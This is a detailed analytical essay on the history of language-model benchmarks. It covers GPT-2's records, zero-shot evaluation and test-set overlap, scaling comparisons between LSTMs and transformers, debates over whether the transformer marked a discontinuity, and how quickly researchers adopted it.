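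OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training text. The architecture hardly changed. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they moved layer normalization to the start of each block, shrank some of the initial weights in deeper networks and doubled the context window to 1,024 tokens.

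The training text, WebText, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, Reddit's measure of approval. Removing duplicates left about eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The team excluded Wikipedia because many benchmarks draw on it.

OpenAI trained four models, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. The smallest matches the original GPT in size, and the second smallest matches BERT-Large. Here, "GPT-2" refers to the largest.

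### Scores against the records of the day

The table gives test scores. Each of OpenAI's four entries is a single model with fixed weights. Lower scores are better, except for accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word from its wider context. The last column compares GPT-2 with the earlier record.

| Benchmark | Earlier record | 117M | 345M | 762M | GPT-2 (1,542M) | GPT-2's gain |
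|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 | 0.26 nats |
| WikiText-2 (perplexity) | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 | 0.76 nats |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 | 0.05 nats |
| enwik8 (bits per character) | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.06 bits |
| text8 (bits per character) | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.10 bits |
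| LAMBADA (perplexity) | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 | 2.45 nats |
| LAMBADA (accuracy, %) | 59.23 | 45.99 | 55.48 | 60.12 | 63.24 | 4.0 points |
| One Billion Word (perplexity) | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 | −0.66 nats |

LSTMs with dynamic evaluation held the previous records on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. GPT-2's gains over the best single LSTMs with fixed weights are larger, at 0.38 nats on Penn Treebank and 1.15 nats on WikiText-2.

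GPT-2's record on WikiText-103 held up much less well. Two months later, Transformer-XL with dynamic evaluation beat it with a perplexity of 16.4, according to NLP-progress, using a sixth of GPT-2's parameters and no training text from outside the benchmark.

On LAMBADA, the earlier perplexity of 99.8 came from the 2016 cache model, so GPT-2's large gain is partly due to an old baseline. The accuracy record depends on a filter that stops GPT-2 from answering with very common words. Without the filter, GPT-2 got 52.66% right, which is below the earlier record, although the system that set that record could choose only among words in the passage.

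GPT-2 did badly on One Billion Word. Radford and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmark has the largest training set and because shuffling its sentences removes all long-range structure. The first reason explains more, since shuffling also deprived the specialized models of context, yet Transformer-XL reached a perplexity of 21.8. Those models had trained on 829 million words of the same kind of news text. GPT-2 beat the specialized models by a wide margin on WikiText-2, which has two million training words, and barely beat them on WikiText-103, which has 103 million, but did worse than they did on One Billion Word. Outside text seems to help most where a benchmark supplies little of its own. Penn Treebank does not fit this pattern, perhaps because its lower-case text and missing punctuation look so unlike a web page.

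### How zero-shot testing breaks the series

GPT-2 was tested zero-shot, meaning without training on the benchmark's own data. Most earlier models in these series had trained on the benchmark's training set, so their scores measured how much a model could learn from a fixed body of text. GPT-2's scores instead measure how well knowledge from a large web corpus transfers to the benchmark.

With dynamic evaluation included, the record loss on Penn Treebank fell by 0.16 nats a year from September 2014 to November 2017. Extending that trend to February 2019 gives a perplexity of about 39, which puts GPT-2's 35.8 seven months ahead. The LSTMs that set the earlier records were trained on 929,000 words and GPT-2, a transformer, on 40 gigabytes of text, but this difference is easy to miss on a chart because the trend looks almost unbroken.

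The tokenizer also changed. Its vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes and adds common byte sequences until it has 50,257 tokens, which lets GPT-2 assign a probability to any text. The researchers compare GPT-2 with word-level models by adding up its loss over the whole test set and dividing by the number of words in the benchmark's original version.

Perplexity depends on which token count the total loss is divided by. The WikiText-103 test set has 245,566 original tokens but 270,329 in the tokenization used for Megatron-LM, a later model of the same design. Dividing by the larger number would lower that model's perplexity from 10.8 to 8.7.

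Even when its score is calculated with the right denominator, GPT-2 has to predict formatting that was rare in its training data, WebText. The benchmarks' placeholder for unknown words appears there only 26 times. The placeholder is very common in Penn Treebank, so an LSTM trained on that dataset learns when to predict it.

Radford and colleagues reduced this handicap with de-tokenizers, programs that undo some of a benchmark's formatting before the test. For example, a WikiText de-tokenizer from Stanford NLP, adapted from Megatron-LM, replaces "@-@" and the spaces around it with a hyphen, and similarly restores commas and decimal points inside numbers. The changes are reversible, so the model's probability for the new text still gives a valid score for the original. But writing a de-tokenizer requires looking at the benchmark's format, which makes the test slightly less than zero-shot.

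De-tokenizers improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. GPT-2 beat the previous record on WikiText-103 by only 0.8 points, so it would probably not have set a new one without them. Its leads on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 were large enough that it would still have led without de-tokenizers.

### Overlap between training and test text

GPT-2's training data, WebText, came from millions of web pages and may have included parts of the test text. Radford and colleagues checked by counting the 8-grams, or runs of eight words, that appear in both WebText and each test set. They ignored capitalization and punctuation, and stored the WebText 8-grams in a compact index with a false-match rate of at most one in 100 million. They also measured each test set's overlap with its own training set.

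| Test set | Overlap with its own training set (%) | Overlap with WebText (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67 | 0.88 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66 | 1.63 |
| enwik8 | 7.50 | 6.31 |
| text8 | 2.34 | 3.94 |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09 | 2.42 |
| One Billion Word | 13.19 | 3.75 |

The benchmarks' test sets overlap by an average of 3.2% with WebText, GPT-2's training data, and 5.9% with their own training sets, so GPT-2 usually had less chance to memorize test passages than its competitors did. One of the 60 articles in the WikiText-103 test set also appears in that benchmark's training set. One Billion Word's test set has a 13% overlap with its training set, which may be another reason the specialized models did so much better than GPT-2 on that benchmark.

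On LAMBADA, the team also removed every example with any overlap and recalculated the scores. Perplexity rose from 8.6 to 8.7 and accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. Memorization does not look like a major cause of GPT-2's results, although an 8-gram count cannot detect a page that restates the same facts in different words. The amount and variety of its training text matter far more for the comparison.

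### Did the largest model depart from the curve?

All four models were trained on the same text and have nearly the same design, so their scores show the effect of size alone. The table gives the fall in loss for each doubling of parameters. The predicted loss for the fourth model is what it would be if loss had kept falling at the rate seen between the second and third.

| Benchmark | 117M to 345M (nats) | 345M to 762M (nats) | 762M to 1,542M (nats) | Predicted perplexity | Actual perplexity |
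|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 34.9 | 35.8 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| LAMBADA | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| One Billion Word | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 36.5 | 42.2 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 18.8 | 17.5 |

On four of the five benchmarks, the largest model did slightly or clearly worse than predicted, which is consistent with diminishing returns to size. On enwik8 and text8, each of the last two increases in model size lowered the score by 0.04 bits, so these benchmarks show no sign of a jump either.

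WikiText-103 is the exception, and the record depended on this exception, since 18.8 would not have beaten the previous best of 18.3. The two WikiText benchmarks use the same test articles and differ only in which rare words they replace with a placeholder. It would be strange for a new ability to appear at 1.5 billion parameters on one version and not on the other. WikiText-103's larger vocabulary may favor a model that knows more rare names, or its scores may reflect inconsistent processing. With only one training run reported at each size, the result is weak evidence of a threshold.

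The model size needed to beat the previous record also varied by benchmark. The smallest model passed the previous record on WikiText-2 and on LAMBADA perplexity, the second-smallest on text8, and the third-smallest on Penn Treebank, enwik8 and LAMBADA accuracy. Only the largest did so on WikiText-103. If OpenAI had published the four models a few months apart, the same results would have looked like steady improvement.

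### Megatron-LM on WikiText-103

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, trained larger models of the same design at Nvidia. Their test perplexities on WikiText-103 were 19.31 with 355 million parameters, 12.76 with 2.5 billion and 10.81 with 8.3 billion. When the paper first appeared in September 2019, the best earlier score was Transformer-XL's 16.4 with dynamic evaluation. The largest model improved on that by 0.42 nats, about the same as the first transformer's gain a year before.

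The largest model did not fit on one GPU, so Shoeybi and colleagues split the matrices in every layer across eight GPUs, in a way that required combining results only twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. They ran 64 of these groups on different parts of each batch. Judging from the reported time per pass through the data, training took about nine days on 512 GPUs, or 113,000 GPU-hours, compared with 240 GPU-hours for the first transformer to set a WikiText-103 record.

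Megatron-LM differed from GPT-2 in training data as well as size. Its 355-million-parameter model beat GPT-2's 345-million-parameter version by 0.31 nats, three-quarters of GPT-2's improvement from growing to 1.5 billion parameters. Megatron-LM's 174-gigabyte training corpus included Wikipedia, except for the articles in the test set. The model had therefore trained on plenty of text from the benchmark's source, though Shoeybi and colleagues call the result zero-shot. Up to 10.8% of the test set's 8-grams appeared in the training text, compared with 2.4% for WebText.

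The test also gave the model generous context, using windows of 1,024 tokens, moving forward 32 tokens at a time and scoring only the last 32 predictions in each window. Within the Megatron-LM family, where all of this stayed the same, each doubling of parameters lowered the loss by 0.15 nats up to 2.5 billion parameters and by 0.10 nats after that. Again, the largest model did not improve more than the trend predicted.

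### Larger investments and new techniques

The same problem came up for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, on the online forum LessWrong. The post *a prior for technological discontinuities* suggested in passing that GPT-3 was "maybe a discontinuity for language models". One commenter objected that GPT-3 had followed a known relationship between size and loss. If GPT-3 did arrive ahead of trend, the commenter argued, the cause was a jump in spending, which is quite different from a jump in technology.

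The distinction matters for forecasting because spending is easier to anticipate. The commenter considered an extreme case, a secret $1 trillion project at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million. At the rate training compute was then growing, such a project would be slightly under four years ahead.

Another participant replied that the researchers' reasons for expecting a result should not affect whether it counts as a discontinuity. Several of the jumps in AI Impacts' historical collection also came from unusual investments. That is a fair point about the definition, since a record can break its trend whatever the cause, but the cause still matters for deciding whether the transformer produced the break.

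GPT-2 fits the investment explanation well. Its architecture was essentially that of GPT, and its smallest version, trained on the same text as the largest, was 0.35 nats behind the Penn Treebank record. Increasing the model's size lowered the loss by 0.61 nats. It is less clear that investment itself jumped. The Mesh-TensorFlow transformer of November 2018 had three times as many parameters as GPT-2, and the mixture-of-experts LSTM of January 2017 had four times as many, though it used only a few of them for each word. The commenter on GPT-3 said spending on language models might have jumped in 2018 or 2019, but guessed that it had not.

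The effects of investment and technique are also hard to separate when the technique makes the investment worthwhile. As with BERT's scores on GLUE, GPT-2's gains are partly due to the transformer if an LSTM could not have been scaled up in the same way.

### Abilities that perplexity may miss

Perplexity can also stay on trend while a more important ability jumps. The participant who defended counting investment jumps made this argument too, and gave reasoning, common sense, writing and programming as possible examples. He or she agreed, however, that GPT-3 was probably not a discontinuity in any strategically important ability. Another commenter doubted that smooth graphs are much use, since a few specialists may watch a number rise steadily while everyone else is surprised.

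LAMBADA is the best example of such a jump for GPT-2. Earlier general language models got 19% of the final words right, and GPT-2 got 52.66% without the filter. But the smallest GPT-2 model accounts for 43% of the improvement in perplexity over the 2016 record, and the rest came gradually as the models got larger.

GPT-2 could also attempt tasks with no task-specific training, given only a suitable prompt. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about documents, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on over 127,000 examples. It did poorly on other tasks. Its summaries scored barely better than three random sentences from the article, and its English-to-French translations scored 5 BLEU on WMT 2014, where the base transformer had reached 38.1 in 2017. It answered 4.1% of the factual questions in another test, about five times as many as the smallest model. These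 results support the idea that useful abilities can emerge from lower loss, but there was no comparable series of zero-shot scores against which to measure a jump.

The quality of the generated text is even harder to plot as a trend. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 could stay coherent for a page or more, and that about half of its samples on familiar topics were reasonable. OpenAI initially withheld the full model because of concerns about misuse. No one could have predicted from the perplexity scores when text would become good enough to prompt that decision. Without comparable ratings of text from earlier models, there is no way to know whether the quality had jumped or had been improving steadily.

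## LSTMs and transformers compared at equal compute

How much of the success of BERT and GPT-2 is due to the transformer depends partly on whether researchers could have scaled up an LSTM in the same way. The record tables cannot settle this. Each group publishes the best model it can train, so successive records usually differ in training budget and tuning, not just architecture.

A scaling experiment holds more of this fixed. Researchers train several sizes of each architecture on the same text, track the loss during each run and count the operations used. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate the count as

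C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters outside the word tables and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter accounts for about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works backward through the network. A small model improves quickly per operation and then levels off, while a larger one starts more slowly and overtakes it. The lowest loss that any size reaches at each level of compute forms a frontier, and comparing two frontiers compares each architecture at its best size for the budget.

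Counting operations leaves out the benefit of parallel training, which the machine-time estimates in the original transformer paper included.

### How a difference in exponents grows into a difference in compute

Along a frontier, the loss above the irreducible floor E usually follows a power law. For an old and a new architecture,

L_old = E + A · C^(−a)

L_new = E + B · C^(−b)

where a and b are the scaling exponents. Suppose the new architecture reaches some loss with compute C. The compute-equivalent gain, G, is the factor by which the old architecture's compute must exceed C to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

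G = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain keeps growing with compute as long as the power laws hold. Below the crossing point, G is less than 1 and the old architecture is better.

Real exponents are available from Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, who compared the two architectures on speech at Amazon. They found 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. To halve the loss above the floor, an LSTM needs 63.5 times as much compute and a transformer 33.7 times as much, so each halving multiplies the transformer's gain by 1.9. With these exponents, G is proportional to C^0.18:

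| Compute relative to the crossing point | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 (the LSTM is better) |
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 |

A small error in an exponent greatly changes the gains at the bottom of the table. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.177 instead of 0.167, the gain at a million times the crossing point would be 4.8 instead of 12.

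The exponents also affect what kind of trend break to expect. If the compute behind the best models grows by a constant factor every year, and g is the natural logarithm of that factor, then ln(L − E) falls by a·g a year with the old architecture and by b·g with the new one. Different exponents therefore change the slope of the trend. If the new architecture is better but the exponents are equal, the level jumps once, when researchers switch, and the slope stays the same. If the exponents differ and researchers switch near the crossing point, the slope changes without a jump. With the speech exponents, the new slope would be only 18% steeper, a change that two years of scattered benchmark records could easily hide.

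### Scaling experiments from 2017 to 2022

Joel Hestness and colleagues published power laws for LSTM language models in December 2017, before such laws were published for transformers, in a paper that did not cite the transformer. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks improved with the same exponent as training text increased. A 2022 study of machine translation by Yamini Bansal and colleagues also found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids.

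Results like these encouraged the view that the exponent depends on the data and hardly at all on the architecture. But Hestness compared two recurrent networks, and Bansal's hybrids were in large part transformers. Both groups also measured how loss falls with the amount of text, and two architectures can improve at the same rate with more text even if one needs far more compute.

At OpenAI, Kaplan and colleagues compared plain LSTMs with transformers. They trained both on 96 gigabytes of web text, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training set, with windows of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the window as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones.

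The size of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore depends on the length of the context window. In a short window, most of the tokens in the average come early, where the two architectures perform similarly. This fits the benchmark record, in which the first record-setting transformer gained much more on whole Wikipedia articles than on One Billion Word's shuffled sentences.

Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments were the first of these to fit compute frontiers to both architectures. They used 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in people's homes, with each second of audio converted into 100 short vectors of sound frequencies. Each model had to reproduce the latest vector and predict the next nine. The LSTMs and transformers differed only in the network between the input and output layers. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the transformers' frontier had the steeper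 slope. Both frontiers fitted the same floor, 0.306, which suggests that it is a property of the recordings.

The speech exponents are weak evidence about how models scale on text. The speech loss was the average absolute error of a predicted sound, not a log-probability, and even small models came close to the lowest achievable loss, which left little room for either architecture to pull ahead. Exponents also vary with the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that when they trained transformers on progressively simpler artificial languages, the exponents changed steadily.

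Yi Tay and colleagues broadened the comparison in 2022 to about ten architectures, including several transformer variants and convolutional networks. The best architecture at one scale was not always the best at another, so a ranking of small models might not hold for larger ones. The study supports the general point about exponents, but it did not include plain LSTMs and so does not measure the gap between them and transformers.

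### The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues

The most direct test on text came much later, from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, so they asked whether some improvements help more at larger scales.

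They trained LSTMs and transformers of several widths on C4, a large collection of web text, in windows of 128 tokens. Their "modern" transformer includes improvements made after 2017. A "retro" version approximates the original, with the older activation function, position signal, normalization and learning-rate schedule. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from each loss and fitted a power law to the frontier from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

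The modern and retro transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent, and the LSTM's was clearly lower. At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, although multiplying the gains from its separate improvements would have predicted 3.43. So the steeper slope came with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the later refinements shifted the line with little change to its slope.

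The paper appeared in November 2025, and a 2026 revision added larger LSTMs and changed the estimates:

| Compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Largest LSTM (millions of parameters) | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| Measured at a high loss (5.3 in the first version) | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Measured at a lower loss (4.4 in the first version) | 26 | 29 |
| Extrapolated to 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
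| Extrapolated to 2023 compute, Kaplan-style transformer | 725 | 352 |

The "Kaplan-style" transformer in the bottom row is the retro design scaled according to older, less efficient advice. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text, with model size (N) growing as compute (C) to the power 0.73. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much efficiency the older advice would lose and counted its correction as a separate improvement, a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute in the first version.

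The 352-fold figure compares a well-proportioned LSTM with a badly proportioned transformer, so on the paper's assumptions it is too low for a comparison of architectures alone. Correcting for this would raise the revised figure to about 1,300.

### Is one LSTM layer a fair baseline?

The experiment's most questionable choice was to give the LSTMs a single layer at every width while making the transformers deeper as they grew wider. The parameter counts show how much this matters.

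The tokenizer has 50,257 entries. At the largest LSTM's width, 384, a word table shared between input and output has 19.3 million parameters. The LSTM layer itself has

8 × 384² ≈ 1.2 million

because each of its four internal components multiplies both the incoming word and the previous summary by a matrix of that width. So 94% of the 20.5 million parameters, and about the same share of the arithmetic for each token, go into the word table. In the smallest LSTM the share is over 99%. A transformer of width 256 in the first version had 16 layers, with roughly 16 million of its 29 million parameters outside the table.

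A larger LSTM in this series is therefore mainly a model with longer word vectors, and very little of the added compute goes to processing context. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the choice. One layer had worked best for a 10-million-parameter LSTM in Melis and colleagues' tuning study. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which did noticeably worse at both the smallest and largest sizes. Droppo and Elibol had found that LSTMs did best with about 256 units of width for every layer.

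The direct test is the best of these reasons, but a second layer would have added only about 6% to the largest LSTM's arithmetic. If the extra layer made the model clearly worse, the cause may have been difficulty in training rather than a limit of stacked LSTMs. Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs had residual connections and layer normalization, which make training easier, while Gundlach and colleagues used what they call a vanilla LSTM. The rule of 256 units per layer gives one layer at width 256 but one and a half at width 384, and it would require many more layers in the extrapolated range. Melis and colleagues' best 24-million-parameter LSTM had four layers.

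The word table also makes the exponent harder to interpret. The table's parameter count grows in proportion to width, while the LSTM layer's grows with the square of width, so at a width of 4,096 the layer would hold about 40% of the parameters instead of 6%. The measured exponent comes from models that use nearly all their compute to score the vocabulary, and nobody knows whether it would rise or fall if scoring took a smaller share.

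### Tuning and window length

Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate but took most other LSTM settings from a model that Melis and colleagues had tuned on Penn Treebank. That model made many passes through a million words, whereas the new models trained on plentiful web text. The older dropout setting did not transfer. Turning dropout off improved a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and the group left it off.

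Other settings may also have hurt the LSTM's results. Melis and colleagues had cut an LSTM's loss on WikiText-2 by 0.15 nats when they retuned settings chosen for Penn Treebank. If poorly tuned settings raised the loss of the LSTMs here by the same amount, then at a loss of 4.4 they would be 2.65 nats above the floor instead of 2.50. With an exponent between 0.05 and 0.1, making up that difference takes 1.8 to 3.2 times as much compute. A 26-fold gap would then shrink to between 8-fold and 14-fold.

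The correction is large because loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. This applies to every estimate of this kind. The transformers may also have been imperfectly tuned, which would have the opposite effect.

The 128-token window probably helped the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind transformers later in a long context. A window this short still allows a meaningful scaling experiment. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several standard language-model scaling results using two-layer transformers with a 100-token context. But the gap between LSTMs and transformers at 128 tokens should not be expected to match the gap at 1,024, even with the same models and compute.

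### From millions of parameters to the frontier

At 20 to 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM would have used about 0.5 to 1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute of the largest models has grown 4.2-fold a year, which implies about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a leading model in 2017. The 77-fold estimate is therefore an extrapolation to 20 to 40 times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments. Their budget for 2023 is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, at least 100,000 times what that LSTM would have used.

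The revision shows that the longer extrapolation, to 2023, is fragile. Between versions, the gaps at the measured scales rose slightly and the 2017 estimate fell by 15%, but the 2023 estimate fell by half. In the revision's sensitivity checks, the total efficiency gain over the LSTM ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

The floor is one source of this uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues set it at 1.9 nats, and other researchers' fits to similar web text range from about 1.7 to 2.0. The measured losses were above 4, where such differences hardly affect the fit. Large models get much closer to the floor, so a difference of 0.2 nats can be a sizable fraction of the remaining loss above it.

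The transformer's advantage grew with scale within the measured range, so that finding is much more reliable than any of the extrapolated values. In the first version, the gap grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as the loss fell from 5.3 to 4.4. Explaining this growth away would require showing that larger LSTMs were tuned worse than smaller ones. That is possible, since the LSTMs had only one layer, but nobody has run the experiment.

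The 77-fold estimate is the relevant one for the records of 2017 to 2019, but it looks high beside the results from translation. The base transformer beat the best single LSTM translation system using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a sixth of the LSTM system's compute. The LSTMs behind the 77-fold estimate lacked the attention that the translation LSTMs had, so a good part of the gap may come from removing it, which researchers in 2017 had no need to do.

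### The 60-fold estimate and other comparisons

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a 7.2-fold gain from the transition from LSTMs to transformers, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues misreport this estimate as 60-fold, and describe their own 2017 estimate as slightly larger than earlier ones.

The 60 probably comes from a nearby sentence citing Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold figure for translation, which covers three years of improvements, not just the transformer.

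The two papers' estimates disagree after the correction, though they appeared to agree before it. Gundlach and colleagues' 77-fold estimate for 2017 is about ten times as large as the earlier one and lies outside its interval. The gap is wider at 2023 compute. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates 6.6-fold, with an interval from 3.2 to 28.2, while the revised paper estimates 352-fold.

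The two methods differ in a way that would produce such a gap. The earlier estimate, a 4.6% reduction in loss, comes from a statistical model of published benchmark scores. In that model, the transformer can lower the loss by a constant percentage, but all architectures have the same exponents. The model therefore could not detect an advantage that grows strongly with scale, even if one existed. On the other hand, its data include LSTMs that many groups had worked hard to improve, while the scaling experiment used one plain LSTM design from one group.

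The difference also affects how much of the apparent 22,000-fold progress the experiment can explain, which was its original purpose. In the first version, the 725-fold gain from the LSTM to the Kaplan-style transformer accounted for most of a 6,930-fold total, within about a factor of three of 22,000. With 7.2 in place of 725, the total would be about 69, leaving nearly all of the progress unexplained.

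In 2025, Jack Sanderson and colleagues arrived at an estimate between these two, putting the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. They suspected that the gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain even at a smaller budget, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 1.5 to 4. They are much closer to each other than either is to 7.2, but both could be too high if the LSTMs used for comparison were weak.

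Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out LSTM designs from after 2018. The most important of these is xLSTM, which a group including Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, introduced in 2024. It has a larger memory and different gates, and its main type of layer can be trained in parallel because it no longer needs the output from the previous word to process the next one. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that these models reached lower losses than transformers with the same compute.

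If that result holds up, recurrent memory alone does not give a model a poor scaling exponent. The result is weaker evidence of what LSTMs could have done in 2017, because xLSTM's designers could draw on years of experience with large transformers and removed the sequential dependence that had defined the older network. Leaving xLSTM out was reasonable for a history of algorithmic progress, but the paper's conclusion applies to plain LSTMs rather than to recurrent networks in general.

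### Did LSTMs stop scaling?

Paul Christiano and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI scaling, argued about this online in 2021. Christiano had said that the move from LSTMs to transformers was too small an improvement to be a precedent for a sudden leap in AI capabilities. He added that he would be surprised by an innovation that made a previously non-scaling approach scale.

Gwern thought the transformer had done this. He said that LSTMs with more than 100 million parameters were practically unknown because they do poorly beyond that size, as Kaplan and colleagues' graph showed. He also extrapolated the speech exponents over a 36,400-fold increase in compute, roughly the distance to GPT-3, and got a 6.4-fold advantage for the transformer. He considered this a lower bound because the speech models were already so close to their floor that a better architecture had little left to gain.

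He saw the transformer as a clean break from recurrent networks, which needed more than minor changes to match it and could not make good use of the compute that transformers later used. Had nobody invented the transformer, he argued, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 that failed, and the field would have been left with models of under 100 million parameters. He thought this was evident because no better recurrent network had appeared to continue the trend.

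Christiano did not dispute that transformers were a big deal, but he denied that they resembled the sort of event that would produce a sudden takeoff. He said that would require researchers to have 10³⁰ FLOP available while using methods that struggle at around 10²⁵, and then to find a method more than ten times as efficient. He expected this to become less likely as a field grows, because a large field leaves less compute unused.

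He also argued that no one could observe a world without transformers, and that what would have happened there depends on what other researchers would have tried. Attention combined with LSTMs was already popular by 2017, and he asked Gwern whether the alternative history removed attention altogether or only the idea of building a whole network from it. He offered to bet on the matter.

The benchmark results don't support the claim of a general stall at 100 million parameters. On One Billion Word, the large LSTM of 2016 had about 151 million parameters in its recurrent layers alone, and perplexity had improved steadily up to that size. Adding a mixture of experts improved it further. But these models processed single sentences, where an LSTM's trouble with distant text hardly shows. Kaplan and colleagues tested windows of 1,024 tokens, which are closer to what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were built to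 handle, and their results support Gwern's reading much better.

Christiano's question about attention is harder for Gwern to answer. RNMT+ had matched the transformer in translation in 2018, and Merity's LSTM with a single attention head came within 0.02 bits of a much larger transformer on enwik8. These results show that the realistic alternative to the transformer was a better network than the plain LSTMs in Kaplan and colleagues' graph. They do not show that an LSTM with attention would have kept scaling, because neither model was anywhere near the size of GPT-3. The absence of a rival in 2021 is also weak evidence that none was possible, since most researchers had little reason to look for one and xLSTM appeared three years later.

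## The delay between publication and adoption

"Attention Is All You Need", posted on 12 June 2017, reported record translation scores on WMT 2014, but the transformer took more than a year to set a record in language modeling. For each benchmark, the table gives the number of months from that date to the first transformer entry and to the first transformer record.

| Benchmark | First entry | Lag (months) | First record | Lag (months) |
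|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2014 (single models) | June 2017 | 0 | June 2017 | 0 |
| GLUE | June 2018 | 12 | June 2018 | 12 |
| enwik8 and text8 | Aug. 2018 | 14 | Aug. 2018 | 14 |
| One Billion Word (single models) | Aug. 2018 | 14 | Sept. 2018 | 15 |
| WikiText-103 | Sept. 2018 | 15 | Sept. 2018 | 15 |
| Penn Treebank | Jan. 2019 | 19 | Feb. 2019, with outside data | 20 |

The 12-month delay on GLUE is an overstatement, because the suite only opened in April 2018 and GPT followed two months later. GPT-2 holds the Penn Treebank record, but among models trained only on the benchmark's own text, no transformer had taken the record by September 2019. If ensembles are counted, the first clear transformer record on One Billion Word came in January 2019, 19 months after the transformer's publication.

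On most of these benchmarks, the first transformer entry also set a record, probably because researchers rarely publish a new model that performs worse than the old one. Al-Rfou and colleagues' first deep character-level transformers, for example, predicted poorly until the group added auxiliary losses. The table therefore shows the time to a publishable success, and the first attempts may have come much earlier.

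### How quickly translation researchers switched

The best count of architectures comes from the annual WMT conference, where teams in the news-translation task describe how they built their systems. The transformer's share of those systems was effectively zero in 2017, when the evaluation took place in April and May and papers were due on 9 June, three days before the transformer paper appeared.

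A year later the transformer was the standard choice. In *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) classify 38 systems, of which 29 (76%) were based on the transformer, four on the basic recurrent design with attention, three on older phrase-based statistics and two on hand-written rules.

Some of the systems counted mixed different architectures. Edinburgh's ensembles for Estonian and Finnish were half transformer and half recurrent, and its systems for other languages were entirely recurrent. Stahlberg, de Gispert and Byrne (August 2018) described Cambridge's entry, which combined transformers with a recurrent, a convolutional and a phrase-based system. They reported that adding the older architectures gave small but consistent gains over strong transformer ensembles.

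Barrault, Bojar and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)*, put the transformer's share at more than 80% for 2019. They call this figure only indicative because it comes from a poll with about 60 responses, so the small rise from 76% means little. Edinburgh and LMU Munich, which both relied on recurrent networks in 2018, had switched to transformers by 2019.

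The University of Maryland switched from transformers for Chinese in 2018 to LSTMs for Kazakh in 2019, when the organizers supplied only about 105,000 Kazakh–English sentence pairs apart from article titles. This choice fits the results on Penn Treebank, where the transformer had no advantage with little training text. But a team from IIIT Hyderabad, working on Gujarati with similarly scarce data, first tried an LSTM with attention and found the transformer more promising.

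Research papers outside translation show a later switch to the transformer. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) ranks the algorithms in papers from ACL, a leading conference on language processing, by their position in a network of joint mentions. The LSTM, introduced in 1997, first appears in the network in 2013. Its ranking peaked after 2015, and its influence began to decline in 2019, a decline the paper links to BERT and its many descendants.

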